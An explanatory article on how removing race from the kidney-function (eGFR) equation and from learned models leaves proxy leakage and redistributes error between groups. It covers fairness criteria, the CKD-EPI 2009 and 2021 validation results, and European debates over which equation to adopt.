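# Removing Race from the Kidney Function Equation and from Learned Models: Proxy Leakage and Subgroup Audits

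## What happens when a protected attribute is removed from a model

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, is doctors' main measure of kidney function. A laboratory can measure it directly by injecting a marker substance and timing how fast the body clears it, but this is too slow and costly for routine care. Doctors usually measure creatinine instead, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. A high level suggests slow filtration. An equation uses that level, together with age and sex, to calculate an estimated GFR, or eGFR. The older US equations also used race. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) explains that, other things being equal, these equations gave Black patients a higher eGFR, meaning healthier kidneys. In 2021 researchers refitted the standard equation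 without race.

Other fields of medicine have faced the same decision. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from their equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures because they judged the loss of accuracy unfair to underserved patients. Developers of machine-learned systems for lending or policing face a similar choice, but their models may have hundreds of inputs, while the creatinine equation has three. The effect of removing a protected attribute depends heavily on the other inputs.

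### Protected attributes, proxies and labels

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. US law recognises two kinds of harm, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes for lending. Disparate treatment means using the attribute, or a stand-in for it, to make a decision. Disparate impact means that a process that appears neutral produces unequal outcomes. Removing the attribute from a model ends its direct use, but the model can still treat people differently through stand-ins, and its outcomes may stay as unequal as before.

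The stand-ins are proxies, meaning inputs that are statistically associated with the protected attribute. Sharma's examples are ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) separates two claims that are often confused. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association in the data, which Tschantz calls capacity. "This credit model uses ZIP code as a proxy for race" describes how the model produces its scores. Capacity is extremely common, and features that look innocent individually can have a high capacity in combination. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure capacity by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining inputs. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that this second model ranks a random member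 of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect recovery gives 1.

A label is the recorded outcome that a developer trains a model to predict. It can differ from the outcome that matters, and by more for some groups than for others. Coots and colleagues use diabetes as an example. A label that combines a blood test with past diagnoses probably captures who has the disease. A label based only on the question "has a doctor ever told you that you have diabetes?" partly reflects who gets to see a doctor, so a model trained on it could underestimate risk in groups with poor access to care.

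### Dropping, refitting and replacing

"Removing race" can mean three operations. Dropping deletes the race term and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. Many hospitals did this before 2021 by reporting the equation's "White/other" value for every patient. Refitting re-estimates all the coefficients from data, without race among the inputs. Replacing substitutes a better measurement for race. For kidney function, the main candidate is cystatin C, a second blood marker, and Coots and colleagues describe the resulting estimates as approximately calibrated across groups.

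Replacing race is attractive when it stood in for something a laboratory can measure, but less clearly so when the substitute is itself a proxy. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for cardiovascular risk leave out race and include a deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code. Coots and colleagues say the index helps account for risk factors that are likely correlated with race. The public may not see this as an improvement. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, reported by Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor in clinical calculators, but only 47.1% were comfortable with a postal code.

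### What refitting does in a linear model

Dropping and refitting can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since neither leaves race in the formula. A linear model shows the difference exactly. Suppose that the truth is

Y = a + bX + cA + e

where Y is the quantity to estimate, X stands for the remaining inputs, A is the protected attribute (coded 0 or 1), and e is noise unrelated to X or A. The coefficient c is the race term: the average difference in Y between people of the two groups who have the same X.

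An analyst who drops the term cA predicts a + bX. The error, defined as the measured value minus the estimate, is cA + e, which averages c in group 1 and zero in group 0. The difference in average error between the groups, called differential bias, is therefore c, whatever the value of X.

Refitting takes one more step. Split A into the part that X predicts linearly and a remainder U that is uncorrelated with X:

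A = d + kX + U

Put this into the first equation and collect terms:

Y = (a + cd) + (b + ck)X + (cU + e)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with X, so with enough data, a least-squares fit of Y on X alone gives these coefficients. The slope on X changes from b to b + ck. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it is how a removed attribute still affects the model through its proxies (proxy leakage).

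The remaining error is cU + e, so the gap in average error is c times the difference between the groups in the average of U. For a 0/1 attribute, that difference equals the covariance of U and A divided by the variance of A. The covariance of U and A is just the variance of U, because the rest of A is uncorrelated with U. And the variance of U divided by the variance of A is the share of A that X fails to explain, 1 − R². Therefore

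gap in average error = c(1 − R²)

The other part, cR², has gone into the predictions by way of X.

Suppose the adjustment for group membership, c, is 10. Dropping it without refitting the model leaves a gap of 10. If the remaining inputs barely predict group membership (R² = 0.05), refitting only reduces the gap to 9.5. If R² = 0.90, refitting reduces it to 1.0, because the model recovers through proxies nine tenths of the adjustment that the analyst meant to delete. The remaining gap is error and the recovered part is leakage, and the two always add up to c.

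Refitting also changes how the error is divided between the groups. Least squares with an intercept makes the average error over the whole population zero. If group 1 is a tenth of the population and R² = 0.05, the refitted estimates are too low by 8.55 on average in group 1 and too high by 0.95 on average in group 0. Dropping the attribute without refitting would leave an average error of 10 in group 1 and zero in group 0.

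The formula is exact for linear least squares, under the assumptions above and in the population that supplied the data. For other learners it is only a guide, because a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees can combine inputs non-linearly and recover more of A than a linear R² measures.

R² is also an average, so it can be low even when a feature identifies some members of a group with certainty. Sharma gives the example of a feature that is 1 for some members of a group and 0 for everyone else. If the group is half the population and one member in ten has a 1, R² is only about 0.05, and with c = 10 the gap is again about 9.5. But the members with a 1 get the full adjustment back and have an average error of zero, while estimates are about 5.3 too low for the other members and about 4.7 too high for non-members. Sharma therefore measures a feature's capacity as a proxy by its most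 revealing value or range of values.

### When leakage repairs an error and when it repeats one

A developer who objects to leakage can also delete the proxies. In the linear model, this lowers R² and raises the gap in error back towards c. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, says that firms typically remove the features they identify as proxies and lose predictive performance. Sharma suggests adjusting the feature instead. For example, the length of an applicant's credit history is useful to a lender but can reveal age, and cutting off the extreme values might keep some of the signal while hiding the applicant's age.

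*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) gives the minimum extra squared error needed to make the average prediction equal in two groups when a model cannot use group membership. The minimum is p₀p₁Δ²/R², where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population, Δ is the gap between the groups' average predictions in the best model, and R² is the share of the variance in group membership that the inputs explain. For groups of equal size and a gap of 10 points, the minimum is about 28 squared points when R² = 0.90 and 100 when R² = 0.25. Removing a gap of a given size adds more error when the proxies are weak, because the correction has to work through inputs that hardly distinguish the groups and must therefore change individual predictions by a large amount.

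Equal predictions can also do harm. Hounzinhin and colleagues study tutoring software that offers help to students with a low predicted chance of success. If one group is actually behind and the model predicts no gap, the software offers that group less help than it needs. In one of their models, the correction raised the Brier score (the average squared error of a predicted probability) by only 0.021 on average, but the extra error runs in one direction for each group.

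If the label is accurate, c is a true difference between the groups at a given X, and leakage makes the estimates more accurate for both groups. But if the label is biased against a group, the fitted c includes the bias, and leakage carries that bias into the estimates.

Ceccon and colleagues tested the second case. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, trained classifiers without the protected attribute, and tested them on unaltered labels. They measured the gap between the groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model correctly identifies. On a dataset of US incomes, where the other inputs predict gender with an AUC of 0.93, the gap was 0.08 with clean labels. It rose to 0.21 when they changed a fifth of the women's favourable labels, and to 0.55 when they changed all of them. On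 an employment dataset where the inputs predict ethnicity less well (AUC 0.68), the gap rose only from 0.05 to 0.09. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so better evidence that the proxies were responsible comes from the income data alone, where the effect of the bad labels shrank as the researchers deleted the inputs most correlated with gender one by one.

Even a real error gap may matter less than its size suggests. Coots and colleagues fitted two linear models of diabetes risk to survey data on about 18,000 US adults. Both used age and body mass index, but only one used race and ethnicity. The model without race substantially underestimated the risk of Asian adults and overestimated that of White adults. Yet 94% of people got the same screening recommendation from both models, and most of the others were close to the 1.5% risk threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening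 are about equal. By a simplified measure of benefit, including race improved the outcome by 0.2%. Whether an error gap or leakage is unfair therefore depends on the label and on the decision that follows.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Machine learning researchers have tried to define equal treatment by a score more precisely, and most of their definitions are versions of three criteria. Let S be the score, Y the outcome and A the protected attribute, and read ⊥ as "is statistically independent of".

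Independence, S ⊥ A, requires the score to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes/no decision, this means equal rates of "yes". Separation, S ⊥ A | Y, requires the score to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. A medical test satisfies separation if its true positive and false positive rates are the same in every group. Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | S, requires the outcome to be equally common in every group among people with the same score. A risk score satisfies sufficiency if it is calibrated within each group, so that in every group, 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

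These criteria conflict when the outcome is more common in one group. For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 ill in the first and 20 in the second, and a test flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in both, so separation holds. In the first group the test flags 40 ill people and 10 healthy ones, so a flagged person has an 80% chance of being ill. In the second it flags 16 ill and 16 healthy people, so the chance is 50% and sufficiency fails. Independence also fails, because the test flags 50 people in the first group and 32 in the second. To raise the second group's chance to 80% while still catching 16 of its 20 ill members, the test could flag only 4 healthy people. Its false positive rate would then be 5% in the second group and 20% in the first, which breaks separation.

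The impossibility theorem is the general result that when base rates differ between groups, no score can satisfy any two of the three criteria at once, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or a score that carries no information. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, so somebody has to choose which criterion matters for the decision at hand.

Deleting A guarantees none of these criteria. In the linear example with a single input X, people with the same estimate have the same X, so their true values average 10 points higher in group 1 than in group 0, and sufficiency fails. A higher R² narrows the gap in average error but doesn't change this 10-point difference. At R² = 0.90, X carries nine points of group difference into the estimates, which will ordinarily violate independence.

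A model can meet a fairness criterion and still lead to bad decisions. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that banning the use of protected attributes and their proxies, or requiring equal error rates, can harm the groups these rules are meant to protect. They consider calibration generally desirable but say it does little to ensure that decisions are equitable. Medicine has debated most of these issues in other terms. Adibi and Sadatsafavi searched seven policy documents in which medical societies revised their use of race, and found no fairness terminology and no citation of a major machine-learning conference.

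### Fairness through unawareness

The idea behind simply deleting a protected attribute is called fairness through unawareness. It holds that a model is fair with respect to any attribute it does not take as an input. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) formally defines a predictor as fair in this sense if the decision process excludes all protected attributes.

Removing a protected attribute from a model has advantages. Anyone can check that it was removed by reading the list of inputs, and removal guarantees that two people whose other data are identical get identical results. It also rules out the plainest form of disparate treatment, direct use of the attribute. Coots and colleagues record a further argument in medicine, that a race term presents race as biologically meaningful and may encourage doctors to treat it that way. This objection would still apply if the race term made the model more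 accurate.

Unawareness is a weak account of what a model does, though, and Tschantz notes that few researchers favour it. It restricts only which inputs the model receives, while leakage depends on R², or how well the remaining inputs predict race. When a model has only a few inputs and they are weakly related to race, deleting race removes most of its influence but increases error. When a model has hundreds of inputs, or uses clinical records or medical images from which models can recover race, deletion may remove very little of that influence.

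It can be hard to predict whether removing a protected attribute will widen or narrow a disparity. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses models trained on the results of police searches. When the other inputs do not fully reveal race, greater bias among officers can widen the gap in average predictions between racial groups if the model includes race and narrow it if the model does not, or the reverse.

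A stricter standard would require that a model's workings not depend on group membership, even indirectly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a test for this. An auditor trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from explanations of the first model's decisions, and treats any success beyond chance as proof of unequal treatment. That conclusion seems too strong. If c = 0 in the linear example, there is no race adjustment to leak. But if X matters to the outcome and its average differs between the groups, its contribution to each estimate will still help predict A, and the model will fail the test. The test detects that the groups differ in something the model uses, which is a much broader condition than leakage.

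Computing c, R² or the gap in error also requires some data on A. A developer who removes race from the records as well as from the model can no longer check what the removal did. Lenders are often in this position because US rules require them to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using data on race or sex, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They commonly estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. Sharma points out that even well-calibrated estimates pull each measured rate of group membership towards the population average, so a strong proxy looks weaker than it is.

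## The kidney equation with and without its race term

Race entered the kidney equations because researchers who measured GFR directly found that Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR. The equations give a lower GFR estimate when creatinine is higher, so without a race term their estimates for Black patients are too low on average. A race term raises those estimates to correct the error.

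An early equation with a race term came from a US study, Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD), in 1999. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, 187 of the study's 1,628 patients were Black, and staff assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. The race factor was 1.18, so a Black patient's estimate was 18% higher than a non-Black patient's when all their other data were the same. A later version used 1.21. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate replacement with a factor of 1.159.

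The usual explanation for the pattern was muscle mass, because muscle produces creatinine. In *What should European nephrology do with the new CKD-EPI equation?*, an editorial from the European Renal Association, Gansevoort, Anders and colleagues (2022) describe how little evidence supported this. Most of the Black participants whose data were used to develop the 2009 equation came from a single study of African Americans with kidney disease and hypertension, and their muscle mass may not have been typical of Black people in the US, let alone elsewhere. Differences in meat consumption, or in how much creatinine the kidney secretes in addition to what it filters, could also have contributed, but researchers had hardly studied either.

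Critics of the race term also argued that race is a social category, not a biological one, that a yes/no factor ignores the diversity within each group, and that building race into a laboratory result may contribute to racism in medicine. They objected in practice, too, because the term made a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than those of a non-Black patient with the same creatinine level, so the Black patient could qualify later for specialist care. In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation (NKF) and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) announced that equations for kidney function should not include race, and their joint task force had to find a replacement.

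### The 2009 and 2021 formulas

The CKD-EPI group fitted its equations by least squares on a logarithmic scale, so each patient characteristic multiplies the estimate by a factor. The 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

and the 2021 equation is

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

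Scr is creatinine in mg/dl, and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent α affects the result only when creatinine is below κ. It is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men in the 2009 equation, and −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men in the 2021 equation. The result is in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface area, shortened to ml/min from here on.

Take a man of 55 with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dl, which is 1.556 times κ. If he is not Black, the 2009 equation gives

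141 × 1.556^−1.209 × 0.9929^55 = 141 × 0.5862 × 0.6758 = 55.9

If he is Black, the race factor raises this to 64.7. The 2021 equation gives the same answer whatever his race:

142 × 1.556^−1.200 × 0.9938^55 = 142 × 0.5885 × 0.7103 = 59.4

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when GFR stays below 60, or when the urine persistently contains too much of the protein albumin. Changing the equation therefore moves this man's estimate from above 60 to below it if he is Black. If he is not, his estimate rises but remains just under 60. With a slightly lower creatinine of 1.35, only the non-Black man's estimate would cross the threshold, rising from 58.4 to 62.0, and he would lose the diagnosis unless he also had too much albumin in his urine.

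### Three versions tested against measured GFR

The CKD-EPI group compared three creatinine equations: the 2009 equation with race, the same equation with the race factor dropped, and the refitted equation. The group did the refit on the data behind the 2009 equation, which came from 10 studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of whom were Black. They tested all three versions on a separate validation set of 12 studies with 4,050 participants, of whom 579 were Black. All participants had a measured GFR. The group also tested equations that use cystatin C, alone or with creatinine.

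In the table, bias is the median of measured GFR minus estimated GFR, in ml/min, so a positive number means the estimates are too low. P30 is the percentage of estimates within 30% of measured GFR. Each gap is the value for Black participants minus the value for other participants.

| Equation | Bias, Black | Bias, non-Black | Gap in bias | P30, Black | P30, non-Black | Gap in P30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
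| Creatinine, with race (2009) | −3.7 | −0.5 | −3.2 | 85.1 | 89.5 | −4.4 |
| Creatinine, race dropped | 7.1 | −0.5 | 7.6 | 86.4 | 89.5 | −3.1 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 | −3.9 | 7.6 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 0.7 |
| Cystatin C, never had a race term (2012) | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 | −4.3 |
| Both markers, with race (2012) | −2.5 | −0.6 | −1.9 | 88.6 | 92.4 | −3.8 |
| Both markers, refitted without race (2021) | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 | 90.5 | 90.8 | −0.3 |

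The race factor in the 2009 equation was too large. It raised the typical Black participant's estimate by 10.8 ml/min, from 7.1 too low to 3.7 too high, when an increase of 7.6 would have given the two groups equal bias. Removing the factor caused a larger error in the opposite direction. The differential bias went from −3.2 to 7.6, more than doubling in size, and the equation now underestimated Black patients' kidney function.

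Refitting did not narrow that gap. It raised typical estimates by about 3.5 ml/min in both groups, which halved the error for Black participants and created one for everyone else. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from 5.6 to 9.5 ml/min, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two errors, 3.6 and 3.9, are similar in size but opposite in sign, so a Black patient and a White patient with the same measured GFR will typically get estimates more than 7 ml/min apart. An auditor who compared only the size of the errors would wrongly conclude that the refitted equation treats the groups almost equally.

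To test whether the gap came from having too few Black participants in the development data, the researchers reweighted those data so that the Black share ranged from 0 to 100%. The bias in each group changed, but the difference between the groups did not. As in the linear example of the previous section, the groups' shares of the data mainly affect how the error is divided between them. The whole error falls on Black patients if the data include no Black participants, and on everyone else if they include only Black participants. When a laboratory simply drops the race factor, the whole error also falls on Black patients.

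The CKD-EPI group took this as a reason to include diverse populations in development data. That is fair, but more diverse data can't close a gap caused by inputs that lack the relevant information.

The researchers also checked the reference measurements, because laboratories measure GFR by several methods that don't agree exactly. When they adjusted the validation data for these differences, the 2009 equation became unbiased for Black participants and underestimated GFR for the others, but the gap between the groups stayed the same. The choice of reference method therefore affects the bias within a group more than the difference between groups.

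### Why bias and P30 disagree

The 2021 equation worsened the disparity by one measure but nearly eliminated it by another, P30, where the gap shrank from 4.4 percentage points to 0.7 and changed sign.

Much of that improvement came from lower accuracy for the majority. P30 rose by 2.1 points among Black participants and fell by 3.0 points among non-Black participants. Both changes narrowed the gap, so both would look like progress in an audit that reported only the gap.

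P30 rose for Black participants even though their typical error was almost the same size before and after, 3.7 too high and then 3.6 too low. The definition of P30 probably explains part of this. For a patient with a measured GFR of 60, any estimate from 42 to 78 counts as accurate. An estimate that is too high by a factor of 1.35 is 81 and fails, while one that is too low by the same factor is 44 and passes. When errors are roughly proportional to GFR, as one would expect from an equation fitted on a logarithmic scale, underestimates are therefore more likely to pass than overestimates. The 2021 equation shifted estimates towards underestimation for Black participants and towards overestimation for everyone else.

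The two measures also capture different kinds of error. P30 reflects how often estimates are off by more than 30%. These large errors matter most for the individual patient, but a shift of a few ml/min in everyone's estimate rarely pushes one past that limit. Bias measures the shift, which is small for any one patient but affects thousands of people near a threshold. For the cystatin C equation, the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. Its gap in bias is only −0.8, small enough to be due to chance, but its gap in P30 is 4.3 points, about as wide as that of the 2009 equation.

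The study also counted how often the estimate and the measurement put a patient in the same standard GFR stage, which is closer to how doctors use the number. With the race equation, the two agreed for 63.2% of Black participants and 68.5% of others, a gap of 5.3 points. Dropping the race term lowered agreement to 59.2% for Black participants and left it unchanged for others, widening the gap to 9.3 points. Refitting the equation without race gave 61.8% and 66.7%, a gap of 4.9 points. On this evidence, refitting was clearly better than dropping the term, but about as unequal as the original equation.

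The group then used a national health survey from 1999 to 2002 to project the number of US adults with an estimate below 60. Among Black adults, the number was 2.08 million with the race equation, 3.32 million with race dropped, and 2.72 million with the refitted 2021 equation. Among other adults, dropping race changed nothing, while refitting reduced the number from 14.75 million to 11.34 million. Although the argument was about Black patients, most of the people the 2021 equation moved across the threshold of 60 were not Black.

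### What creatinine, age and sex still carry

In the previous section's linear model, refitting leaves a gap of c(1 − R²), where R² is the share of group membership that the remaining inputs explain. The gap in bias was 7.6 both before and after refitting, which suggests that creatinine, age and sex explain very little of race. This is plausible because Black and non-Black populations both include people of all ages and both sexes, and creatinine varies far more with kidney disease than with race.

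A small part of the race adjustment leaked into the other coefficients. The yearly age factor changed from 0.9929 to 0.9938, so estimates now fall more slowly with age. For a man with a creatinine of 0.9, the 2021 equation gives a result 3.5% above the old non-Black value at age 30 and 7.8% above it at 75. Black participants in the development data were older on average than the others (52.8 against 44.3 years). Age was therefore a weak proxy for race, and least squares gave older people of every race a larger share of the adjustment previously applied to Black participants.

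That seems the most likely reason the new equation does worst among older people who are not Black. Gansevoort and colleagues note that in non-Black people over 65, the overestimate grew from about 1 ml/min to about 6 ml/min.

A proxy that a model learns in one population can work in the opposite direction in another. The association between age and race reversed in the validation data, where Black participants were younger on average (53.6 years against 57.6), so the leakage through age slightly favoured the other participants. This may be why refitting did not narrow the gap even by the small amount expected from the development data.

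The inputs also carry race in a second sense, which matters more here. Creatinine is a poor guide to whether a patient is Black, but at the same measured GFR it is higher on average in Black people. The race term was meant to correct for this. Without it, the difference passes into the estimate, so eGFR differs more by race among people with equally healthy kidneys than it did before. For example, if a Black man's creatinine is 10.7% higher than that of a White man whose kidneys filter equally well, the exponent of −1.200 makes his eGFR about 11.5% lower.

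### Muscle, ancestry and cystatin C

The 10.7% figure comes from Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*. They looked for a way to make the correction without using race. They studied 1,248 US adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black, who had undergone direct GFR measurement and a range of other tests. They fitted equations to about two thirds of the participants and tested the equations on the rest.

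With creatinine, age and sex alone, estimates were 4.0 ml/min too low for Black participants and 0.9 ml/min too high for others. When the equation included race, both groups' estimates were about 1 ml/min too low. P30, the share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR, was 86% for Black participants with or without race, so it did not reveal the loss of accuracy. The share within 10%, P10, fell from 42% to 31% when race was left out.

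Differences in muscle explained less of the race coefficient than supporters of that explanation had assumed. In the full sample, Black participants had a measured GFR 12.8% higher than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted for height, fat-free mass, an electrical measure of body composition and the amount of creatinine excreted in urine over 24 hours, the difference fell only to 8.7%. Adjusting for body-mass index alone slightly increased it. They found no difference in how much creatinine the kidneys secreted, and Black participants reported eating less protein. Roughly two thirds of the race coefficient therefore remained after adjustment for measurements that few clinics could collect routinely.

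Genetic ancestry worked as well as race in the equation, but the comparison has limited value because the two are nearly the same variable in this sample. The median share of African ancestry was 82.6% among Black participants and 0.2% among the others. At a given creatinine, measured GFR was 1.6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of African ancestry. Over the average difference of about 78 points between the groups, this compounds to 13%, close to the race coefficient of 13.6% in the same data. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that social or economic factors associated with race could produce the same result.

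Comparisons within a group are better evidence of a genetic contribution. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which argues against the 2021 change, cites a study of African Americans in which creatinine was 1% higher for each additional 10 points of African ancestry. It also cites data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, where adjusting for ancestry removed most of the association between Black ethnicity and creatinine. Hsu and colleagues point out that earlier US studies of ancestry did not include measured GFR, so the higher creatinine could have reflected either higher production or poorer kidney function. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* has since suggested a possible mechanism, linking higher creatinine to variants of a gene involved in making creatine, which muscle breaks down into creatinine.

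This evidence weakens the claim that the creatinine difference is unrelated to biology. It gives less support to the old race term, which added the same 15.9% for a patient with 20% African ancestry as for one with 90%. The multiplier has also varied, from 1.21 in the later MDRD equation to 1.159 in the 2009 equation and 1.128 in the full sample of Hsu and colleagues, so its size depends considerably on whom the researchers enrol.

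Cystatin C avoids most of this dispute. In Hsu and colleagues' sample, levels differed by only 0.03% between Black and non-Black participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR. An equation with cystatin C, age and sex underestimated GFR by 0.3 ml/min in both groups, with a P10 of 41% for Black participants, and adding race or ancestry did not improve it. Hsu and colleagues concluded that their data did not support removing race from creatinine equations, and that doctors should use cystatin C instead. However, all their participants had kidney disease, with an average measured GFR of 48, so the result may not apply to healthy people.

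Results were mostly similar in the CKD-EPI validation data, which included people with healthier kidneys. The equation using cystatin C alone had almost no bias in either group, but it was no more accurate for individuals than the creatinine equation. The equation combining both markers was the most accurate. After it was refitted without race, the difference in bias between the groups was 3.0, less than half that of the creatinine equation, and P30 was above 90% in both groups. The original combined equation had also needed a smaller race factor than the creatinine equation, 1.080 instead of 1.159, because cystatin C supplied information that creatinine alone did not. Adding cystatin C improved the estimates, whereas refitting the creatinine equation without race had only redistributed the error between the groups.

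### The task force's choice

The NKF-ASN task force worked for ten months. It identified 26 ways to estimate GFR, with or without race, and narrowed them to five. It judged these on the availability of laboratory tests, ease of implementation, diversity of the development data, performance against measured GFR, consequences for care and research, and how well each approach served patients. Its main recommendation was that all US laboratories immediately adopt the refitted creatinine equation.

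The task force recommended the equation because it does not use race in calculating or reporting the result, its developers had included diverse participants, every laboratory could start using it immediately, and it performed acceptably without disproportionately affecting any one group. The task force also called for research into new markers and much wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm results in patients who have kidney disease or are at risk of it.

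The most accurate option was not adopted first because it required cystatin C, which was less widely available than creatinine. Every hospital already measured creatinine, whereas Hsu and colleagues list cost, calibration and standardisation as obstacles to routine use of cystatin C. A national change that depended on cystatin C would have taken longer, and hospitals would have kept using different equations in the meantime.

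The last reason, about consequences, is harder to assess. It is a good argument for refitting over dropping, because dropping leaves non-Black patients' results unchanged and gives Black patients an error of 7.1 ml/min, while refitting splits the error almost evenly. But the two options only distribute the disparity differently, and neither reduces it. Someone who thinks that a patient's race should make no difference to the expected result at a given measured GFR would prefer the 2009 equation, whose gap between the groups was less than half as large. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* makes essentially this case. The task force gave more weight to keeping race out of the calculation. Four of the refitted equation's developers were also on the task force, although their paper states that its conclusions are not the task force's official position.

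These differences are all small compared with the uncertainty in a single patient's estimate. In the validation data, the 2021 equation was wrong by more than 30% for about one person in eight. For the man of 55, the 5.3 ml/min difference between his old and new estimates matters mainly because a threshold lies between them, and his doctor would learn more from a cystatin C test than from the choice of creatinine equation.

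### Objections from Europe

Gansevoort and colleagues explain that nearly all European countries already used the 2009 equation without its race factor, because the law did not permit them to collect data on ethnicity. Adopting the 2021 equation in these countries would therefore remove no race factor, but it would raise kidney function estimates for the White majority.

The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) tested the effect on 13,856 people with a measured GFR, 1,572 of them Black. Gansevoort and colleagues report that the 2021 equation overestimated GFR in White Europeans by 6.0 ml/min, compared with 3.0 for the 2009 equation, while the consortium's own equation underestimated it by 0.3. An equation usually performs best when tested by the group that developed it, and the European studies measured GFR by different methods from the American ones. Still, the CKD-EPI group also found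 an overestimate, of 3.9, in its own validation data.

Fu, Coresh and colleagues (2022), in *Removing race from the CKD-EPI equation and its impact on prognosis*, used the new equation to recalculate eGFR for 1.6 million adults in Stockholm. Half of the estimates rose by 3.9 ml/min or more, and the share of people with an eGFR below 60 fell from 5.1% to 3.8%. The people whom the new equation moved into a healthier category had a higher risk of death and cardiovascular disease than others with a similar eGFR, which suggests that some of them should not have been moved. Overall, the two equations predicted kidney failure, cardiovascular disease and death about equally well.

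The European Renal Association's editorial therefore advised against adopting the new equation for now, as did the European federation of laboratory medicine. In the federation's statement, *The new, race-free, Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Consortium (CKD-EPI) equation*, Delanaye, Schaeffner and colleagues argue that the race factor was a specifically American problem. In studies from Europe, Africa and Brazil, the 2009 equation had worked better for Black patients without the factor. They add that the factor was the same for men and women, although creatinine hardly differs between Black and White women in the US.

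This argument is strong for White Europeans, but the evidence is less reassuring for Black Europeans. In the consortium's data, the 2021 equation underestimated their kidney function by 3.5 ml/min. The 2009 equation without its race factor gives lower results than the 2021 equation for nearly every adult, so it presumably underestimates Black Europeans' kidney function even more. Keeping the old equation favors the accuracy of the majority's results over that of a minority's, as dropping race did in the US.

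The most recent European study to compare ethnic groups supports the 2021 equation. Huisman, Vosters and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation*, applied the equations to 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. Replacing the 2009 equation, with its race term, with the 2021 equation raised the share of people with an eGFR below 60 from 1.3% to 2.3% among participants of African Surinamese origin and from 1.4% to 2.9% among Ghanaians. The share fell from 1.2% to 0.8% among people of non-African descent. The 2009 equation without race gave 3.5% for the African Surinamese group and 4.1% for the Ghanaian group, so Dutch laboratories that switched from it to the 2021 equation would reduce the difference between groups.

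Huisman and colleagues found that the 2009 and 2021 equations agreed on who had chronic kidney disease in about 99% of cases, and called them interchangeable. Agreement was this high largely because of the sample. The average age was 44, and fewer than 300 participants had an eGFR below 60 by either equation. About 2,300 had excess albumin in their urine, which counts as kidney disease whatever the eGFR. An elderly population would show more disagreement. The study also did not measure GFR. After adjustment for age and sex, eGFR in the two groups of African descent was 3 to 5 ml/min higher than in the other groups with the race factor, and about 9 to 10 ml/min lower without it. If the groups' kidneys were equally healthy, the right correction would lie between the full race factor and none. But hypertension was much more common in the groups of African descent, so their kidneys may not have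 been as healthy.

The choice of equation mattered much more in a Romanian hospital study. In *When equations disagree*, Preda, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compared three equations on 135,630 creatinine results from 60,323 patients. Among men over 65, the share in the healthiest category, with an eGFR of 90 or more, was 16% with the 2009 equation, 27% with the 2021 equation and 2% with the EKFC equation. In some age groups, up to 29% of patients with kidney disease no longer met the definition after a switch to the 2021 equation. Preda and colleagues had no measured GFR either, so their figures show how far the equations differ but not which is right.

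European opinion seems to be moving towards the EKFC equation. International guidelines from 2024 advise laboratories to choose an equation validated for their own population, and *Recommendations for European laboratories based on the KDIGO 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* (2024) describes the EKFC equation as better suited to Europe than the 2021 CKD-EPI equation. Delanaye, a member of the consortium, argues in a later article that it improves accuracy, especially in young adults, and that the moderate rise in diagnoses it causes probably reflects better detection.

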